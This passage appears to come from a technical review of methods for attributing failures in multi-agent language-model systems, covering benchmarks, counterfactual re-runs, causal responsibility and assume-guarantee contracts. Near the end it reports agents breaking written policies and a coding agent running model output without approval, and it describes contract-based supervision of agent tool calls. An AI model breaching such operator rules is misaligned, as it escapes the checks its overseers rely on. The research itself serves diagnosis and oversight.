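| Liao and colleagues | October | Who&When, Magentic-One runs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | October | Who&When, CaptainAgent runs | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | October | Who&When, Magentic-One runs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | October | Who&When Pro, Magentic-One runs | 84.0% | 80.9% |
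| Deng and colleagues | October | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | October | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The September method had access to the correct answer to each task, but the October methods did not. The September method's two figures come from different language models. Across all 184 runs in Who&When, the figures imply that DeFA found the labelled step in 97, BLADE in 86, and the method of Liao and colleagues in 82.

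The choice of benchmark can affect results more than the choice of method. Who&When Pro contains errors that researchers inserted deliberately, which makes the labels more certain but may also make the errors easier to spot. Guo and colleagues found that the inserted error could be identified in some records without diagnosing the failure. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the step with the error was the only one whose content differed from the orchestrator's own ledger. They removed such clues before testing. ASCon's step accuracy falls from 63% on TracerTraj, where it trained on similar runs, to 20% on Who&When.

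Newer language models account for part of the progress since 2025. When Deng and colleagues repeated the three 2025 methods on Who&When with GLM-5.2, the best of them found 31.5% of the faulty steps. DeFA, with the same model, found 52.7%. DeFA's lead over reading everything at once shrinks if a prediction one step away from the label also counts as correct. Reading everything at once then rises from 17.9% to 46.7%, while DeFA rises only to 57.1%. The simpler method therefore often misses by a single step, and some of these misses may be mistakes in numbering the steps.

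Some of the measured accuracy also reflects agreement with the benchmark's rule for assigning blame. When several repairs would work, the method of Liao and colleagues uses fixed principles to decide, for instance, whether to blame the agent that made a bad plan or the agent that carried it out. A method tuned to Who&When in this way could interpret TraceElephant's logs perfectly and still lose points by blaming the search agent where the correct label is the verifier.

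### What better methods can and cannot gain

In 83.2% of the Who&When runs, DeFA considered the labelled step when making its final decision. It chose that step in 52.7% of all runs and a different one in 30.5%. Better reasoning about causes could resolve some of these mismatches, and a clearer labelling rule might resolve others. There is also room for better methods on long runs, since DeFA's step accuracy falls from 45.8% on runs of 11 to 32 steps to 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130.

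Missing records can also make a fault impossible to localize. DeFA could trace the wrong film count to the assistant because the log contained the table that the web agent had retrieved. Without that table, no method could tell from the log whether the web agent had retrieved a bad table or the assistant had misread a good one.

The 21% estimate gives a rough idea of how much of the remaining error comes from missing records. It amounts to about 39 of the 184 runs, and DeFA missed the labelled step in 87. The estimate is a lower bound, but if the true figure is close to it, at least 48 of those misses must have another cause, so methods could still improve a lot even on output-only logs. A method can also match the label in a run whose failure nobody can reliably attribute, but that match is weak evidence of a correct diagnosis, since the experts who wrote the labels seem to have worked from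 much the same logs.

In TraceElephant, the choice of method mattered about as much as the completeness of the record. With full traces, step accuracy ranged from 13% for a method that repeatedly halves the log to 30% for the agentic method. Removing inputs and metadata lowered the agentic method's accuracy to 17%. None of the five newer papers tested its method on TraceElephant, so it is unclear how much accuracy a stronger method would lose without the inputs. It might recover some of them from the replies, for instance when an agent repeats part of its instructions.

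Developers who run their own agents don't have to rely on such guesses. Chen and colleagues saved the inputs with a program that required no changes to the agents' prompts or logic. However, full traces can contain private information that a developer would need to protect.

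## An orchestrator and its browsing agent: failures that more than one repair would prevent

Even a complete trace can show two agents going wrong at the same point. In one Who&When run, the Magentic-One team had to identify the architects of a Chicago building. The first clue was a picture on a NASA website from the first week of August 2015. The orchestrator told WebSurfer, the team's browsing agent, to select 2015 in the site's calendar, but the calendar had no control for choosing a year. WebSurfer clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that both agents failed and that blaming only one would be a mistake.

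Using the calendar was only the second of four attempts in the run. In the first, WebSurfer scrolled through the picture archive. In the third, it went back to scrolling, and the team then thought of guessing the address of the right page. The fourth ended when a content filter blocked a request to the language model. The benchmark's only label marks a step in the first attempt, where WebSurfer did not jump to the bottom of the page as instructed. That may well have been a mistake, but each later attempt gave the team another chance, so correcting that step may have been only one of several ways to save the run.

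### Labels that a second review could not confirm

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When runs on questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and judged the label uncertain in 14 of them. Nine of the uncertain runs contained several attempts, each with its own possible errors. In five, poor coordination made it unclear which agent was responsible. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had two of these problems, so the counts add up to more than 14.

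The team then measured how often two language models chose the labelled step.

| Label | Runs | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 14 | 24% | 7% |
| Clear | 15 | 44% | 53% |

Over all 29 runs, these figures average about 34% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-5. GPT-5 would therefore rank slightly lower on the benchmark, although it did better on the runs where the label was clear.

The groups are small, and the runs with clear labels may also have been easier. In five of those runs, the labelled step is one where a content filter blocked a request, which is probably easier to spot than a bad search query. Most of the uncertain runs had several attempts, so a model had more places to look. Label quality probably explains part of the gap between the rows, but this comparison doesn't show how much.

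### Testing a diagnosis by editing the run

Ma and colleagues' alternative is to treat each diagnosis as a hypothesis and test it. Their method, DoVer (short for "do-then-verify"), works as follows:

1. A language model divides the log into attempts, with a new one starting wherever the team makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected agent and step and gives its reason.
3. The model writes an edit that should correct the mistake. The edit changes either the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions to another agent.
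4. The system restores the state saved at that step, applies the edit and continues from there. It does this three times, because the agents may act differently each time.
5. Language models compare the new runs with the old one, checking whether the agents followed the edit and how many milestones on the way to the answer they reached.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. If fewer succeed, but the agents followed the edit in at least two re-runs, the hypothesis is partially validated if those re-runs made substantial progress and refuted if they did not. All other hypotheses are inconclusive, usually because the agents did not follow the edit.

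| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful re-runs | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The paper summarizes this as repairing 18% to 28% of failed attempts and validating or refuting 30% to 60% of hypotheses. The repair rate was 49% on GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems that a different agent system worked on.

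These are shares of attempts, not of failed runs. The 99 edited attempts in the second row came from only 25 runs, so the 16 validated repairs could belong to 16 different runs or to far fewer. Ma and colleagues report that several distinct edits could each repair the same task, but they don't say how many tasks had more than one repair. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar method, which replaces one step at a time and re-executes what follows. The method found a minimal repair for 42.7% of failed runs.

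### What a successful repair proves

A successful re-run proves that the system could still complete the task from that step with the edited message, but not that the edit made the difference, because a second try might have succeeded anyway. If the unedited system would succeed in 30% of re-runs from the same step, an edit with no effect would count as validated about 22% of the time. This matters most for GSMPlus, where the agents had solved 91% of the 2,400 problems on the first try. Some of their failures were probably bad luck that a re-run without the edit would also have overcome.

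Ma and colleagues don't report unedited re-runs as a control. They did try two other methods, which critique the final answer, then either revise it or let the agents continue for another round. Neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. This is evidence that intervening early works better than making corrections at the end of a run. But neither method repeats the run from the suspected step, so the results don't show how often an unedited re-run would succeed by chance.

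*Causal Agent Replay* includes the missing control. It redraws the agent's action at a step without editing anything, then lets the run continue. Because this also redraws every later action, a harmless early step can seem important only because a later decision came out differently. The paper therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still has a detectable effect. Like TraceElephant's rule, this has the drawback of favoring the last missed chance to prevent the failure over the original mistake. The paper validates the method only on small simulated systems.

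The restored state must match the original too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that neither DoVer nor similar methods report measuring this. They tested their own snapshots in an environment where tools failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. The snapshots omitted the current position in the random number sequence. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 at a 20% failure rate. Saving the position removed every difference. The final result was the same in all cases, so this is more a reason to check the replay than to doubt DoVer's repairs.

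DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, so even a repair that clearly works may not identify the faulty agent. Ma and colleagues recorded new runs because the published logs lacked the information needed to resume them. For the Chicago task, the hypothesis was that WebSurfer had been scrolling aimlessly, so the orchestrator's instruction was changed to have it search the archive by date and keyword. WebSurfer then found the picture, which led to the city of Marquette, then to the Marquette Building and its architects, Holabird & Roche. The more precise instruction was enough, but a better browsing agent might have succeeded with the old one.

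The model that writes the edits also has the correct answer. Its prompt forbids revealing the answer, but a model that has it can more easily choose an instruction that steers the search toward it. Some successful edits may therefore have given the agents extra help instead of correcting a mistake.

When a run still fails after an edit, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the agent may have been unable to carry out the edit. In one GAIA run, the hypothesis was that WebSurfer could not find a data file, although it had already opened that file. The edit told it to open the file, it did so, and the run failed again. That refutation is convincing because WebSurfer had never made the supposed mistake. In another run, the edit told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. The researchers later added such a tool and improved how WebSurfer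 handled PDF files. DoVer's edits then solved this task and two others that had been inconclusive. The edits alone had not been enough, but the paper doesn't report whether the tool changes alone would have been.

### Three experts and 289 runs

Ma and colleagues still relied on their own judgment when they reviewed the labels. *MP-Bench*, a benchmark from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measures disagreement more directly. Three experts independently annotated the same 289 runs, 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from CaptainAgent. For every step, they recorded whether it was wrong, why, and what the agent should have done.

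All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked as wrong. Two experts marked 27.8%, and a single expert marked the other 56.1%. According to In and colleagues, pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, where each case is a step. The three shares imply that a pair disagreed on about 56% of the marked steps on average, which fits the reported maximum. Including the steps that nobody marked would make the experts seem to agree much more.

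The analysts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. In the paper's illustration, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks they can start by writing code, so only the first marks an early coding step as wrong.

But the experts' task was to mark every incorrect action, including repeats of the same mistake, rather than to identify what caused the run to fail. Two experts could agree on which error ruined a run and still disagree about minor ones. The 60% figure therefore does not measure disagreement about the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run.

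### Do single-answer benchmarks understate the models?

In and colleagues also tested six language models. Each model analyzed every run three times, and the researchers ranked the steps by how often the model had marked them. They compared this ranking with the experts' using a score that gives most credit for putting the widely agreed errors near the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

On the Magentic-One runs, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. On the shorter CaptainAgent runs, they scored between 0.39 and 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guessing. In and colleagues conclude that models can attribute failures, and that the near-random results on Who&When came from the false assumption that each failure has one correct answer.

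Several things differ in this comparison. The ranking score gives partial credit, while Who&When requires an exact match. Most of the models were also newer than GPT-4o, which produced the main 2025 results. A cleaner test would score the same models on the same runs, once against a single label and once against the experts' ranking.

Part of the low accuracy came from the original prompt. Ma and colleagues found that it did not number the steps, and that the answer was sometimes a step number beyond the end of the log. Adding numbers raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 21% on the Magentic-One runs and from 15% to 40% on the CaptainAgent runs. The labels were the same, so ambiguity in them can't explain this improvement.

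Newer models score well above chance even when each run has only one labelled step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with prompting alone. The models found the labelled step in 43% to 52% of CaptainAgent runs and 25% to 39% of Magentic-One runs. Random guessing would find it in about 19% and 4% of runs, respectively.

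Accuracy also depends on how researchers get an answer out of a model. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the best prompt found 14% of the labelled steps in CaptainAgent runs, while the classifier found 48%. The classifier learned from other labelled runs, so it may partly have learned the annotators' habits. Still, the model's written answers poorly reflected the information available in its activations.

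*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that people disagree when asked for a single decisive error. Its annotators had to choose the earliest decisive mistake that was not later repaired, in runs that averaged 156 steps. When two annotators labelled the same run, they agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts reviewed the disagreements to produce the final labels.

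The strongest existing method tested found 13.2% of the labeled steps, and the paper's new method found 24.1%. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model might do better. But if disagreement between people were the only problem, a good method should match the labels about as often as two people match each other. Both methods fall well short of that, which seems to be due to the difficulty of long runs.

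Each of the 12,326 runs in *Who&When Pro* exactly repeats the beginning of a successful run, up to an error that the researchers planted. DeFA is much more accurate there than on Who&When, which is consistent with In and colleagues' claim, though the planted errors may just be easier to spot. Even a planted error can have more than one repair. A later agent might have been able to catch it, so adding a check could save the run, as removing the error would.

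On balance, single labels understate the models' performance, because some reasonable answers count as wrong. But weaker models and unnumbered logs also contributed to the early results, so In and colleagues go too far in attributing those results to single labels alone.

### When is an error a cause?

A list of plausible errors does not explain how they combined to produce the failure. The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, under which an error is a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. Who&When uses this test to define a decisive error. But if either of two errors would have been enough to produce the failure, then oddly neither counts as a cause, because the failure would still happen if only one were corrected.

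Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl that handles such cases. It describes a system as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. Roughly, an event X is a cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of setting other variables under which changing X would prevent the outcome, while leaving X as it was would still produce it. The second part must remain true even if other variables on the path from X to the outcome return to their original values.
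3. X contains no unnecessary parts.

The degree of responsibility measures how far the actual situation was from one in which X alone would have decided the outcome:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on X. If X is not a cause, its degree is 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote has a degree of 1, because changing it alone would change the result. In an 11–0 election, five other votes must change first, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

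### Four cases with a router and an expert

The following cases apply these definitions to routed AI systems, which Chockler and Halpern don't do. A user asks how much tax is due. Router R should send the query and the correct tax year to tax expert A.

The variables record errors rather than choices. If they recorded choices, R's correct choice of A could count as a cause of failure whenever another expert would have guessed the right figure.

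**A's error is the sole cause.** R makes no error. It sends A the query with the correct year, and A uses the wrong tax rate. Correcting A's error would prevent the failure, so that error has a degree of 1.

R attaches the wrong year, and A leaves out some of the income. Either error alone would make the total wrong, and the two don't cancel out, so neither passes the but-for test. If A's error were absent, however, the failure would depend on R's, and vice versa. Each error has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because one other variable has to change before the failure depends on it.

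**The errors cause failure only together.** R attaches the wrong year. A is supposed to check the year against the user's message but skips the check. Correcting either error would prevent the failure, so both pass the but-for test and have a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1 because they are not shares of a total.

**R's error pre-empts A's.** As in the earlier example that needed both repairs, R wrongly sends the query to B, which answers badly, and A has a flaw that would have made it fail too. Neither R's error nor A's flaw passes the but-for test. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, R's error is a cause and A's flaw is not, because A's flaw did not contribute to the bad answer.

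| Case | Repair R only | Repair A only | Repair both | But-for causes | Degree for R | Degree for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's error is the sole cause | Failure | Success | Success | A's error | 0 | 1 |
| Either error is enough | Failure | Failure | Success | None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only together | Success | Success | Success | Both errors | 1 | 1 |
| R's error pre-empts A's | Failure | Failure | Success | None | 1 or 1/2 | 0 |

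R's degree in the last row depends on which imaginary situations are allowed. If we hold fixed the fact that A gave no bad answer, correct routing by R would prevent the failure without any other change, so R's degree is 1. But this imagines a flawed A receiving the query and not failing. If that is too unrealistic to allow, A's flaw must be removed first, and R's degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in their example where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first.

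The second and fourth rows have identical repair results, so repairs alone cannot show whether A's error contributed to the failure. The trace can, because the route label shows whether the query reached A. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a model similarly has to record whose rock hit the bottle, as well as who threw, to identify Suzy's throw rather than Billy's as the cause.

### Single edits and single labels

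DoVer tests one edit at a time, so it can reject a correct diagnosis. If a run contains two errors and either is enough to make it fail, an edit that corrects only one leaves the run failing. If the agents follow the edit and make little progress, the method counts the hypothesis as refuted, even though the error was a cause of the failure. Testing both corrections together would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of suspected steps.

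If two errors cause failure only together, separate edits can validate two hypotheses that blame different agents. Both hypotheses are correct, but a benchmark with one label must count one of them as wrong. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReCast* that unlabeled steps are not necessarily free of errors. In the second and fourth rows of the table, no single correction saves the run, so strictly there is no decisive error to label.

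The calendar exchange could belong to more than one row. If either a valid instruction from the orchestrator or a report from WebSurfer that the control was missing would have prevented the failure, both errors were needed to cause it. If WebSurfer would have clicked the wrong thing even after a valid instruction, and the orchestrator would have ignored a report, either error alone may have been enough. DoVer can test the effect of a valid instruction by editing the orchestrator's message, but it can't test the effect of a report because it does not edit WebSurfer's replies. With real agents, each "success" or "failure" in the table would be a rate over many re-runs.

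For such handoffs, LongRCA Bench has annotators assign the label to the instruction if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out without repairing it. They assign it to the recipient only if the recipient introduces the decisive error itself, for example by departing from the instruction. This rule works well when an agent follows a bad instruction. Here the instruction was impossible and WebSurfer also departed from it, so annotators would still have to decide which error was decisive.

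### What a degree of responsibility leaves out

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. The degree is less useful for choosing a repair, because in the pre-emption case R's error can have a degree of 1 even though repairing R alone would not correct the answer. An engineer who expects similar queries should also repair A, even though A's flaw did not cause this failure.

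The degree also does not reflect how many different repairs require a component. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation (2021)* gives an example with three players, in which the two smallest groups that can change the outcome are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. All three players get a degree of 1/2, although player 3 is in both groups.

The same thing can happen in a routed system. Suppose R garbles a query and sends it to two experts, A and B, both of which are also flawed, and a reliable checker passes on any correct answer. The system succeeds only if someone repairs R and at least one expert. R, A and B each have a degree of 1/2. The Shapley value, which averages over all repair orders, gives R 2/3 and each expert 1/6, because every successful repair must include R.

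When two errors have the same degree, people may still regard one as the main cause. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical, because normality is known to affect people's causal judgments. If R almost never attaches the wrong year and A is not normally expected to check it, an engineer might reasonably focus on R. If checking the year is A's main job, the skipped check seems as serious as R's error.

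Chockler and Halpern also distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew before acting. An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the bullet has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what the agent should have known.

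Suppose the orchestrator's impossible instruction was a cause of the failed calendar attempt. The orchestrator's degree of responsibility would be the same whether or not it had information about the calendar, but its degree of blame would be higher if its input included a description showing no way to choose a year. To calculate the degree of blame, an engineer would need the orchestrator's full input and a standard for what it should have checked before giving the instruction.

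## Written contracts between components: who broke which requirement

Blame for the failed calendar attempt would have been easier to assign if someone had written down what the orchestrator must check before giving an instruction and what WebSurfer must do with an instruction it can't carry out. Engineers who build systems from separately designed parts often write such requirements as assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each component must deliver and under what conditions.

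### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract is a pair C = (a, g), where a is a set of assumptions about the component's inputs and g is a set of guarantees about its outputs. A component meets the contract if g holds whenever a holds. Checking a contract against a log can give three results:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Result | Is the component at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | ACTIVE | No |
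| Hold | Broken | FAIL | Yes |
| Broken | Hold or broken | IDLE | No, whatever it did |

*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) uses these results to trace failures in systems that combine software with physical machinery. The method starts from a case where the whole system's assumptions held but one of its guarantees did not.

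One of their examples has three components. M1 takes an input i between 0 and 2 and guarantees an output a of at most 2. M2 takes an input j between 0 and 2 and guarantees an output b of at most 3. M3 assumes that a and b are each at most 5, and guarantees an output o no larger than a or b. The program Pacti combines the three contracts into a system contract that guarantees that o is at most 2. Pacti derives this from o ≤ a and a ≤ 2. The researchers extended Pacti to record which component conditions it used to derive each system guarantee.

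Suppose the log shows i = 1, j = 1, a = 2, b = 7 and o = 3, so the system guarantee is broken. The search then goes as follows:

1. M1's guarantee, a ≤ 2, holds.
2. M3's guarantee, o ≤ a, is broken.
3. M3's assumption that b ≤ 5 is broken too, so M3 is idle and not at fault.
4. That assumption depends on M2's guarantee, b ≤ 3, which is broken.
5. M2's assumptions about j hold, so M2 is at fault.

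The search evaluates seven of the ten conditions in the contracts (the paper counts six).

The contract is rather lenient with M3. It allows any output once b is too large, even though the guarantee M3 broke concerned a, which was within its limits. If the designer had instead written two contracts for M3, one guaranteeing o ≤ a whenever a ≤ 5 and the other guaranteeing o ≤ b whenever b ≤ 5, the same log would put M3 at fault, and the search would never reach M2. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that when one component's fault breaks another's assumptions, their method can't determine whether the second component also failed.

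### A car that lost sight of the queue

The paper's main example is loosely based on Alice, Caltech's self-driving car in a 2007 race. As Alice braked for an intersection, its lidars tilted toward the ground and stopped detecting the cars already waiting there. Once Alice had stopped, the lidars detected the cars again, but they seemed to have just arrived, so Alice drove into the intersection ahead of them.

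The model has three components:

- Perception assumes that visibility is not poor, and guarantees to report a waiting car exactly where there is one.
- The planner assumes that Alice had a single place in the queue a moment ago, and guarantees to update that place as other cars leave.
- The tracker assumes that the road is not icy, and guarantees that Alice moves exactly when it is first in the queue.

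In the log, three other cars wait throughout. Alice starts fourth in the order but moves one step later, which breaks five of the system's 212 guarantees. Graebener and colleagues trace these violations to 50 of the 656 component conditions (7.6%) and find that the perception component had failed to report the other cars.

Almost all of the saving came from skipping unrelated guarantees that the researchers had added to imitate a larger system. They added 100 to each component, which makes 600 over the two time steps. The other 56 of the 656 conditions came from the contracts described above, and the method still had to check 50 of them, so it hardly narrowed the search within the relevant part of the system.

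The method can also help engineers decide what to record. The log of Alice's run left out the cars that perception reported and Alice's place in the queue after the first moment. Before a test, an engineer can choose a system guarantee, look up the component conditions behind it, and make sure the log will include the values needed to check them. Graebener and colleagues prove that, with a complete log, their method identifies a faulty component whenever a system guarantee is broken. It can't find faults that don't affect any system guarantee, including two faults that cancel each other out.

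A FAIL result can also mean that the contract left out a condition the component needed. Alice's lidars were apparently working but pointed at the ground. If the designers had included "the car is not braking hard" among perception's assumptions, perception would have been idle. The next step would have been to look for a component that guaranteed gentle braking, but none of the three did.

### Would the failure have happened anyway?

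A component can break its contract without contributing to the failure. In 2015, Gössler and Le Métayer proposed *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, which asks what the outcome would have been if a component had behaved correctly. Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, apply this question to systems where timing matters. Their test has four steps:

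1. Keep the suspected component's log up to the point where it first broke its specification, and discard the rest.
2. Discard anything in the other logs that could not have happened if the suspect had behaved correctly.
3. Continue the run from there in every way that the specifications allow, but leave in place any breach by another component that did not depend on the suspect.
4. Count the suspect's breach as a cause if the system requirement holds in every continuation.

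This is a form of but-for test. It takes the alternative behavior from the specifications and uses a program to check all the continuations at once, whereas DoVer re-runs the system.

In one example, three processes take turns using a shared resource. P2 may start between times 3 and 4, P3 may not start before time 7, and each may hold the resource for at most one unit of time. In the first log, P2 starts at time 2, before P1 has released the resource, and P3 starts at time 6, when no other process is using it. Both violate their specifications, but only P2 causes a clash.

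| System | Breaches in the log | Breaches that caused the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource, first log | P2 and P3 start early | P2's |
| Shared resource, second log | P2 releases late and P3 starts early | Each of them |
| Pacemaker | One unit omits a signal and another paces the heart too early | The early pacing |
| Chemical reactor | The controller and two cooling rods break their timing rules | The controller's and the second rod's |

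In the pacemaker, one unit sent a pulse 200 milliseconds after the ventricle's last beat, when it should have waited at least 850 milliseconds. The pulse did not depend on the missing signal, so correcting that signal would not have prevented the pulse.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei can also test several components as a group, for instance when one supplier made them all. If either of two breaches would have been enough to produce the failure, neither counts as a cause on its own, but the two together do.

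### Contracts for a router and two experts

None of these papers covers a router that chooses between experts. The following contracts are derived from their definitions, for the router R and experts A and B of the earlier examples:

- R assumes that each query belongs to A's domain or B's, and guarantees to send it to the matching expert.
- A assumes that each query it receives belongs to A's domain, and guarantees a correct answer. B's contract is the same for B's domain.

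Together, these contracts guarantee a correct answer to any query from either domain.

| Query belongs to | Sent to | Answer | R | Expert that answered | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's domain | A | Wrong | ACTIVE | FAIL | A |
| A's domain | B | Wrong | FAIL | IDLE | R |
| A's domain | B | Right | FAIL | IDLE | R, though the system did not fail |
| Neither domain | A | Wrong | IDLE | IDLE | Neither |

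The first three rows match the diagnoses that Reiter's theory gives when the log includes the route. In the second row, B is not at fault because its input condition failed. In the last row, the query met neither component's input condition, so neither is at fault.

Gössler and Le Métayer's question matters when both components break their contracts. Suppose R must also report each query to a billing service. R sends a tax question to A, the right expert, but doesn't report it, and A uses the wrong tax rate. Both breached their contracts, but only A's breach caused the wrong answer.

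Their test can also give a different result from re-running the real system. In the earlier case, R wrongly sends the query to B, but A would have failed on it too. In the continuations, A behaves as its contract requires, so R's error counts as the cause, even though sending the query to A in the real system would still produce a wrong answer.

### When every contract was kept

Sometimes every component meets its contract and the user still gets a bad result. Suppose R's contract requires it to forward the user's latest message to the right expert. A's contract requires it to answer the message it receives correctly, using the current tax year if the message doesn't name one. A user who mentioned 2024 two messages ago now asks how much tax is due, and A answers for 2026, the current year. R and A both met their contracts, so the fault lies in the design, which didn't require any component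 to pass on the year.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei exclude such cases by assuming that the design is correct, meaning that the system requirement can fail only if some component breaks its specification. Engineers can check this assumption in advance by combining the contracts. In the tax example, the combined contracts guarantee a correct answer only for the year in the latest message or, if it names none, the current year. An engineer who compared this guarantee with what users need could find the gap before anyone asked a question.

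That comparison works only if someone has stated the need precisely. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) distinguishes a specification, which a machine can be built to meet, from a requirement about the world where it operates. For example, a system may record every payment as within budget while the service being paid adds fees that the record doesn't show, so no check of the record against the contract would reveal the overspending.

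Queries outside both domains can also expose a design fault. If the operator has promised to answer any query, that promise exceeds what the components' contracts can support. If the operator guarantees answers only in the two domains, the system's contract doesn't cover other queries, so strictly there is no failure to explain.

A designer can close this coverage gap by writing a different contract. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract for an AI agent lists a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or referring the matter to someone else. If R's contract required it to decline queries outside both domains, forwarding one to A would be R's fault. The designer therefore decides, when writing the contracts, which component is responsible for such queries.

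Bredereke, Larsson and colleagues (2006) note in *04511 Breakout Group*, a short report of a seminar discussion, that sometimes nobody can assign blame to any group smaller than the whole set of components, and that the designer who assembled them is not necessarily at fault. They add that blaming the wrong component may be better than blaming none, because it at least starts an investigation.

### Contracts for language-model agents

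Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply contracts to language models. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*. They had language-model agents work out, without seeing the code, what each call's contract should contain, then compared the results with the checks in the code. Human reviewers checked each stage.

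At 82% of these call sites, the code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met their whole expected contract. One coding agent ran any model reply that contained a certain kind of code block, without checking that anyone had approved running it. Nearly half of all model outputs could affect what the program did next, and 73% of those never reached a person. A router's choice also affects what the program does next, so a bad one can easily go unnoticed.

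Weng and colleagues point out that a guarantee about a model's output holds only where the surrounding program checks that output. So if a model names a tool that doesn't exist and the program tries to use it, both are at fault, the model for naming the tool and the program for skipping a simple check.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against assume-guarantee contracts. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If the service supplies bad data, the contract's guarantee doesn't apply, and the agent is not at fault for the refund. Other agents' actions count as part of the environment. Xiao and colleagues leave splitting contracts across a team of agents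 to future work, so their method doesn't yet trace a failure through several agents the way Graebener and colleagues trace one through components.

*Maat* (2026) works closer to the boundary between agents, checking each message against a contract before the receiving agent uses it. The rules are fixed, so the same message and settings always give the same result. Such a check can catch a bad handoff before the receiver's own mistakes make the fault harder to locate.

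Agents often break contracts in runs that succeed. Xiao and colleagues found that in 97% to 99% of successful recorded customer-service runs, Claude 3.7, an older model, messaged the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the written policies forbid. Finding this breach in one of its failed runs would therefore explain very little. In a controlled experiment reported by Han, the system broke its own rules for accepting or weighting evidence in 72 runs, for instance by counting two copies of one news story as independent, and still gave the right answer in 43 of them. Contract checks on agents therefore need something like Gössler and Le Métayer's question to separate harmful breaches from harmless ones.

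### Guarantees that are hard to check

ContrAgent's customer-service contracts covered 37 policy rules that it could check from the names, contents and order of tool calls. It can't check whether an answer is true. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets limits on resources and time, which are also fairly easy to measure. In the router example, A guarantees a correct answer, which is much harder to check while the system runs, because a program that could reliably check every answer to a tax question would need most of a tax expert's knowledge.

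In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe that tasks such as mathematical proofs can be checked automatically, while open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. They suggest splitting a task until each part has a verifiable result. This could help with the tax question if one part looks up the rate and another does the arithmetic, but choosing which rules apply may remain a matter of judgment. Where no check is available at run time, an expert can still grade the answer later, so the contract can be used to investigate a failure but can't stop the bad answer from reaching the user.

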